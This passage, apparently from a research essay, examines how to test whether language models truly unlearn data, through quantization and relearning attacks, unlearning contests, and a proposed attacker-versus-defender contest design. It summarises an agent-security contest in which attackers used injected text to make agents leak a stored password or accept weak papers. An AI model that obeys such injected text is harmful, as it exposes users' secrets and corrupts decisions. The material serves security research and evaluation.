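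Rounding uses no text, so it cannot teach the model a fact, and the attack needs no control for new learning. But rounding can make any model slightly worse, so the unlearned model must be compared with a rounded copy of the original. Sondej and colleagues made this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. Each number below is the average probability, in per cent, that the model gives a token of the correct answer to a biology question. For attacks that involve training, it is the highest value over ten passes.

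| Attack | Original model | After NPO | After RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Training on unrelated Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Training on biology text from the web | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |

Rounding to four bits narrows the gap between the original model and the NPO model from 2.3 points to 0.7, an apparent recovery of most of what NPO had suppressed. But NPO had suppressed very little and the test had only 95 questions, so the result neither confirms nor refutes a catastrophic failure. RepSelect had suppressed much more, and rounding brought none of it back.

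The SemEval organisers describe no test with rounded weights, and their scores do not measure how much an entry changed the weights. Entries that made small changes would be most at risk from rounding. ZJUKLAB's merging method discarded the smallest changes, which may have protected its entry somewhat, but only a test on the model could confirm this.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

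An attacker who has the weights can also train the model further. In the usual *relearning attack*, the attacker trains it briefly on the forget set and measures how fast the knowledge returns. The result is hard to interpret, because a model that gives Antoinette Gold's birth date after ten steps may have kept the date all along or just learned it from the attacker. The number of steps does not show which happened, since nobody knows how many a model without the information would need.

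Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by splitting the forgotten facts into two independent groups, T and V, so that knowing all of T doesn't help anyone guess V. After the developer unlearns both groups, the attacker trains the model on T and tests it on V. This training may lead the model to answer questions about V again if the method only taught it to withhold this kind of fact, but it cannot restore information about V that the method removed.

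Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, if the SemEval organisers had invented a different birth date for Antoinette Gold, the weights after unlearning would be the same apart from chance. As with any attack, failure to recover the facts does not prove removal. A method that hid every fact in a different part of the network might defeat the attack without removing anything.

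The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters: gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers. Three of their four datasets covered knowledge from the model's original training: the years of historical events, general MMLU questions, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping facts. The fourth contained randomly generated names and birth years, which they taught the model before unlearning. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts and multiple-choice questions for the attack. In each run, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

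They measured the *recovery rate*, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. The recovery rate was at least 88% on all three datasets of existing knowledge for every method that kept accuracy on retained knowledge within 5% of the original. On the historical dates, the attack still restored much of the forgotten knowledge even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained knowledge to 25%.

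A model without any knowledge gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right, so the recovery rate overstates how much knowledge an attack restores. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the attack restored about 79% of the original model's accuracy above chance, which is still a large share.

On the random birthdays, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. In their clearest control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on group T. Its best accuracy on group V was 31.2%, close to guessing, so RMU's high recovery rate cannot come from the attack teaching the answers. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is near what a model with no knowledge of them would achieve, so the other two methods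 may have removed most of this information.

Deeb and Roger first reached a different conclusion, using an earlier version of the dataset in which some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. The attack recovered the information in that version. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the information after unlearning with gradient difference or incorrect answers, which shows how much the test depends on its data. The three datasets of existing knowledge have no control model that never saw the facts, so the independence of those facts rests on how the researchers selected and filtered them.

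### What the design suggests about the SemEval entries

The random birthdays closely resemble SemEval's invented people, so the birthday result is moderately encouraging for AILS-NTUA, YNU and SHA256, which all used forms of gradient difference. The resemblance also limits what their success proves about real deletion requests, because Deeb and Roger found that the same method failed on knowledge from a model's original training. They suspect that further training changes a model more superficially than its original training does, which makes those changes easier to reverse.

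Mr. Snuffleupagus used RMU, the family of methods after which forgotten birthdays came back, and preferred to alter late layers. Deeb and Roger checked that their attack works on an extreme version of late-layer unlearning. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model until it answered 98% correctly, then froze that half and changed only the second half during unlearning. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on those the model was meant to keep. After training on group T, accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays rose to 83%. A method that changes only later layers can thus pass a test of the model's answers while the earlier layers still hold the facts.

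SemEval's question test could not detect this because it measured answers before any further training. The membership attack did indicate a problem for Mr. Snuffleupagus. But Deeb and Roger point out that such attacks test whether an example was in the training data, not whether the model retains a particular fact.

The organisers could have applied the T-and-V design to their own data. The forget set contained 203 invented people with random birth dates, telephone numbers and social security numbers. An evaluator could train each entry's model on the details of half of these people and ask it about the other half, leaving out email addresses because anyone can derive them from the names. The control would be OLMo trained further on the retain set alone and then attacked in the same way. The attack would also address the problem of a model that answers "252525", because it would teach the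 model to write dates again. If the model then gave wrong but plausible dates as often as the control did, that would be much better evidence of removal than its original answer.

### Training on harmless text

Shengyuan Hu and colleagues attack unlearned models by training them on harmless text that may concern the same field but does not state the forgotten facts. They call this *benign relearning*. Sondej and colleagues write that this work and that of Deeb and Roger restored most unlearned models, and that Łucki and colleagues added evidence from prompts with examples and unfamiliar inputs.

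In their own test on Llama-3.1-8B, however, benign training recovered almost nothing. Ten passes over 282 biology documents from the web raised the NPO model's answer probability from 13.7% to 14.2%. The original model's rose slightly more, from 16.0% to 16.6%, so the increase probably reflects general improvement in the subject. Unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on the NPO model. As with rounding, the attack had little to restore because NPO had left so much knowledge accessible.

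Without the original model as a control, even this small rise might have looked like the return of forgotten facts. A SemEval version of the attack would also need a control, preferably a model trained only on the retain set. Otherwise, stock phrases that biographies share could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

### Do attacks on the weights ask too much?

Some deletion requests don't require protection against someone who can retrain the model. If a company offers only a chat service and keeps its weights private, users cannot round the weights or train them on biology text. Deeb and Roger accept that removing information is more than safety strictly requires, since information that is hard enough to reach may do no harm. They still prefer removal as the standard, partly because evaluators tend to overestimate how well a model resists clever prompts.

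The objection is weaker for SemEval. Ramakrishna and colleagues described the purpose of unlearning as removing sensitive information from a model's "parametric memory", meaning its weights. The contest also used OLMo, whose weights anyone can download, so the developer cannot withdraw access after a new attack appears, and an attacker can train the model for as long as they like. Even on a chat service, repeating and combining questions is ordinary use.

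A second weakness of relearning attacks is that they partly measure how easily a model learns. If two models lack a fact, the one that knows more about the subject may learn it faster. Some defences exploit this by making further training difficult, which slows an attacker down without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one of them, RepNoise, and recovered about as much as by training the original model, once they had tried many learning rates and numbers of passes. Their design copes better with differences in learning speed because the attacker never trains the model on the facts used to test it. But it takes a lot of resources, only works for facts that are independent of each other, and cannot easily test whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

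### Methods that resist some attacks

RepSelect is based on an explanation of why further training restores forgotten knowledge. Sondej and colleagues looked at the directions in which a model's internal activations vary most when it reads the forget set. The strongest directions mostly reflect content also found in ordinary text, such as common words and broad terms like "virus". Within the directions they analysed, the 50 strongest accounted for 33% to 41% of the change that common unlearning methods made to the weights, and for 34% of the change an attacker made by training on the forgotten subject. The attacker's training therefore changes the weights largely in the same directions as the unlearning it is meant to undo.

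RepSelect weakens these directions before it changes the model. It finds the 512 strongest in the weight gradients, then multiplies the component along each direction i by

λ_min / λ_i,

where λ_i is the direction's strength and λ_min that of the weakest of the 512. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps only a tenth of its component. With this change, the 50 strongest directions received about 6% of the update.

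Across three models and five datasets, the reduction in answer probability that remained after an attack was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five common methods. In the table above, for example, training on other hazardous facts left the RepSelect model 13 points below the original model and the NPO model only 2 points below. The same training raised the original model's score by only 0.8 points, so it taught the model little about the test questions. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and concentrated training on the weaker directions recovered less than one who used ordinary training.

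The resistance was weaker for behaviour than for knowledge. After the Llama model unlearned abusive answers about animals, the average probability it gave to each token of such an answer was 0.128. Further training raised it to 0.178, only about 13% below the original model under the same attack. The knowledge came from the models' original training, so there is no model retrained without it to compare against, and nobody can say whether a biology score of 2% is what a model that never learned the material would get or a sign of over-unlearning. Sondej and colleagues invite others to develop more adaptive attacks.

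They avoided TOFU and MUSE, citing Deeb and Roger's warning about knowledge that researchers insert by further training and noting that neither benchmark includes relearning attacks. Other recent work still relies on these benchmarks. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the difficulty of finding good settings for an unlearning method. In its TOFU experiments, the results first improved and then got worse while the training loss kept moving in the same direction, so a developer could not use the loss to decide when to stop. The SemEval winner had similar difficulty choosing the number of passes.

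Their solution is to average the weights of several models, as ZJUKLAB had done in SemEval. One version starts with the original model and two unlearned ones and searches for the best mixture. The researchers report that this makes the choice of settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient. To compare mixtures, they use

100 × √(forget score² + (1 − retain score)²),

where lower is better and both scores measure how readily the model reproduces text. Like SemEval's score, this formula treats a forget score of 0 as ideal. A mixture may also contain a share of the original weights, which reduces the change that unlearning made. If a smaller change is easier to reverse, a mixture that scores better could be more vulnerable to rounding or further training.

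Yang and colleagues used the methods in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software package that lets researchers run TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with the same code. The package corrects some weaknesses of the original benchmarks. TOFU tested models on the same questions it had used for training, which can inflate results, according to the package's documentation. The developers also added membership attacks to TOFU and MUSE, and a wider set of tests for damage to general abilities.

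*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as agents, counts 13 unlearning methods and 16 measures in the package but criticises it for observing the model through a single output channel, since information that disappears from direct answers could surface elsewhere. The criticism is too sweeping, because membership attacks examine the probabilities behind the answers. It applies more clearly to SemEval's question test, where a model could earn full marks by leaving a telephone number out of its direct answer and still reveal it in another kind of output.

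## Contests in which people attack the entries

The NeurIPS and SemEval organisers chose their tests before the first entry arrived. A contest could also reward people for studying the finished entries and finding attacks that work on them. A search for unlearning contests held in 2025 and 2026 found none that did this. In the closest one, entrants attacked models that the organisers themselves had altered.

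### Recent unlearning contests

SVELA was a shared task at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. The organisers trained two small Llama models on biographies of invented film actors, then used one of five methods to make each model unlearn some of them (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026, *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*). An entrant's program could ask the model 20 questions about an actor and read its weights, and then had to decide whether the model had retained the actor's biography, unlearned it or never been trained on it. The organisers kept the unlearning methods secret because they wanted detectors that work on any method. They also ran the programs on other models that entrants had never seen.

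For each of the three answers, the organisers computed an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of times the program was right when it gave that answer) and recall (the share of actors in that group that it found). They then averaged the three scores. In the data, 64% of the facts were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never used. A program that guessed at random in these proportions would score 0.33. The best entry scored 0.343 on the smaller model and 0.356 on the larger one. Its F1 for forgotten actors was at most 0.177, compared with 0.16 for guessing.

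Savelli and colleagues point out that unlearning is meant to make forgotten facts look like facts the model never saw, so the detectors' low scores could mean that the methods work. The detectors could also have been weak. Only four teams described their detectors, and none mentioned sampling many answers or training the model further. Repeated sampling had already exposed models altered with gradient difference, one of the five methods. The detectors were slightly better at recognising forgotten facts after preference optimisation, probably because it teaches a model to say that it doesn't know.

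Entrants in the 2025 Genμ Challenge had to make Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, unable to draw certain concepts. If the concept was "golden retriever", the model still had to draw other breeds of dog. Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge* gives the score as the harmonic mean of five accuracies, two of which measure resistance to indirect and adversarial prompts. An entry therefore scores much lower if adversarial prompts bring a concept back.

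However, the organisers gave entrants the file of prompts behind the leaderboard, and entrants ran the evaluation script themselves before a committee reviewed the models. No attacker tailored an attack to a particular entry. The committee broke ties in favour of the entry that had changed the weights least, a doubtful rule for a contest about robustness because small changes may be the easiest to undo by rounding or further training. U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* (2025) offered the three best teams co-authorship of a paper if they beat the baseline. In *Genm*, Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark and test widely used unlearning algorithms on it.

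ECCV, a computer vision conference, listed a third workshop and challenge on unlearning and model editing for 9 September 2026. NeurIPS (2026) announced 16 competitions for the year, none with "unlearning" in its title. IEEE SaTML's *Call for Participation* announced a related contest for early 2026 that asked entrants to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The organisers had planted a different backdoor in each model and did not disclose how.

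### A contest between attackers and defenders

In March and April 2026, teams attacked one another's entries in a contest about the security of AI agents. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports that teams submitted 21 attack programs and 20 defence programs, and that the organisers added a simple one of each. Every program used the same open language model, gpt-oss-20b, so the teams competed on the prompts and code they built around it.

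In one scenario, the defender decides which papers a conference should accept. The attacker controls an author's reply to the reviewers and wins if the defender accepts a paper whose scores are too low. In another, the defender is a coding assistant that has a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to make the assistant reveal it. Teams practised on ten scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 others.

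Each attack program received a goal and had up to ten attempts to achieve it. After each attempt, it received the defender's answer and the checker's verdict, while the defender kept no memory of earlier attempts. Each attack program faced every defence program except its own team's. Jain and colleagues compare both sides by the *attack success rate*, the share of battles the attacker won. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 battles, or about 20%. Defenders lost between 5.7% and 32.2% of their battles, and only one team did worse than the organisers' simple defence, which lost 29.6%.

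Team T10 had the lowest loss rate because Jain and colleagues excluded battles in which a program failed to give a usable answer, and T10's program failed in about half of its battles. The original competition records had counted these failures as wins for the attacker. By that rule, T10 would have lost about 53% of its battles and finished last. An unlearning contest would have to make a similar decision about how to score a model that answers "252525" when asked for a birth date.

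Some attacks also won without doing what the scenario was meant to prevent. In a code review scenario, for example, the attacker could win by repairing the faulty code and then having it approved. When Jain and colleagues applied stricter rules to all scenarios, the number of wins fell by about a third, to 2,328.

Defenders could have protected themselves by refusing everything, so the organisers also tested them on harmless requests. With up to three attempts per topic, the median team passed 99.1% of these tests, and teams' pass rates had almost no correlation with how well they resisted attacks. But the harmless requests came from the practice scenarios, and the records do not show whether each team used the same version of its program in both tests.

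### What adaptation added

The contest had no earlier ranking to compare with the results of the attacks, but Jain and colleagues show the effect of adaptation in a separate experiment. They had three commercial models attack and defend against each other in 945 battles. On the first attempt, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in no battles and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1%, so the three defenders looked almost equally safe. After 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

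Attackers did better when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. In three scenarios, attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none, although both groups had 15 attempts.

The models also had opposite weaknesses that the overall rates did not show. In a larger test of three scenarios, attackers obtained the password from Claude in 30 of 60 battles and from Gemini in 3. They persuaded Gemini to accept the paper in 26 of 60 battles and never persuaded Claude. A user protecting a password would therefore choose a different model from a conference organiser. Similarly, the woman who wants her photographs forgotten might not choose the method with the best average F.

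### An unlearning contest in two stages

An unlearning contest could borrow from these cases. The illustrative design below uses the face classifier from 2023 because retraining such a small network to produce reference models takes little compute.

In the first stage, the organisers rank all entries as they did in 2023. Triantafillou and colleagues counted 1,923 submissions, too many for people to study one by one, so only the ten best go on to the second stage. The organisers publish the code of these entries and freeze them so that teams can't patch them against each attack as it appears. A patch can stop one kind of attack and leave another weakness in place. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in the conference scenario but stayed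 at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

Attackers receive the code, the photographs in the forget set, a fixed amount of computing time and practice networks labelled by whether they have unlearned the photographs. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* describes such tests as games between a challenger, who unlearns the data, and an adversary with specified access and tools. Stating the access in advance shows what kind of attacker an entry has withstood.

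Each attacker submits a program, and the organisers run it on hidden networks, as SVELA's organisers did. For every finalist, they prepare 200 networks that have unlearned the forget set and mix them with decoys that were never trained on it. The program has to identify the decoys.

An entry that adds noise to the weights leaves a recognisable pattern in them. An attacker who can read the weights could use that pattern to tell the unlearned networks from the decoys without finding any trace of the woman's photographs. When attackers may read the weights, the organisers therefore also run the finalist's code on the decoys, which are retrained references, using the same forget set. Both groups then show the code's effects, but only the unlearned networks have ever been trained on her photographs. This comparison could miss over-unlearning, since the code may distort both groups in the same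 way, so the organisers run another test with untouched references, in which attackers see only outputs.

With many attack programs, one will look strong by luck, so the organisers use half of the hidden networks to find the strongest attack on each finalist and the other half to measure it. Suppose that in the second half, the strongest attack on entry A misclassifies 10 of 100 decoys as unlearned networks and 30 of 100 unlearned networks as decoys. With δ = 0, the 2023 formula gives an ε of log(0.70 / 0.10), or about 1.95. Four weaker attacks on A each make 40 errors of each kind, which gives an ε of 0.41. All five attacks on entry B make 30 errors of each kind, which gives 0.85.

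A has the better average result over the attacks, 0.71 against 0.85, but B is clearly better against the strongest attack. The second comparison is more useful for the woman, because an attacker who wants to know about her will use the attack that works. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition organisers called their definition of unlearning "non-worst case". Scoring by the strongest attack covers the worst case among the attackers who took part, but not among the people in the forget set. Ranking entries by their single worst photograph could produce a tie, so the organisers would have to publish results for the most exposed people separately.

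Finalists can also tie if attackers have so much computing time that they break every entry, or so little that every entry looks safe, as all three models nearly did on the first attempt in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Reporting ε at several levels of access and computing time would show which entries fail first.

### What the second stage would cost

The 2023 contest allowed an average of 56 seconds for each unlearning run and aimed for about a fifth of retraining time, so training one network took roughly five minutes. The hidden tests need 200 original networks and 200 retrained references, which all ten finalists can share, and 400 unlearning runs for each finalist. This would take about 93 hours on one machine like those used in the contest. A practice collection of the same size would double the time to about eight days, not counting the attacks.

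Training hundreds of reference models would take far too much computation for a language model with seven billion parameters. SVELA instead used invented actors who had never been in the training data as decoys within the same model. This tests whether an attacker can tell a forgotten person from one the model was never trained on, but not whether the model resembles a retrained one.

If attackers may choose their targets, many will probably pick the winner or an entry that looks easy, and other entries will seem safe because nobody has studied them. Attacks developed against one entry are a poor test of another. When Jain and colleagues replayed input sequences that had beaten one model, the sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on other models in only 12%. Running every attack program against every finalist, as the agent contest did, helps only if the programs adapt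 to each target. The organisers could also assign finalists to attackers at random and offer a separate prize for the strongest attack on each one. The replay result is another reason to repeat every attack, because a third of the trials failed even on the original target.

A weak field of attackers is hard to notice. In the 945 battles, GPT-5.4 won only 5% of its attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 17% against the same three defenders. If GPT-5.4 had been the only attacker, all three would have looked safer than they were. Stronger or more numerous attackers will also raise an entry's ε even if the entry stays the same, so scores from contests with different attackers are not comparable.

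The organisers can check the attackers by adding two entries of their own. One is the 2023 baseline, a single pass of training on the retain set, which had the lowest F in the re-runs. If no attack does well against it, failed attacks on the other entries are very weak evidence of forgetting. The other is full retraining, which should have an ε near 0. If an attack appears to succeed against it, the test is probably revealing which networks are decoys.

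Attacks that train the model further raise the old problem of telling whether it recovered the forgotten data or learned it anew. Jain and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they searched the defenders' entire output for protected text. The number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152, but in some of the added cases the defender had only repeated text that the attacker supplied. In the face contest, the decoys largely solve this problem. An attacker may train every hidden network on the woman's photographs, but this doesn't help him tell the unlearned networks from the decoys if both learn the photographs equally fast.

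A language model contest without retrained references could use Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about others. It would need another control, such as asking the same questions about people who were never in the training data. The model cannot recover facts about those people, so only the amount by which it scores higher on the forgotten people would count as recovery.
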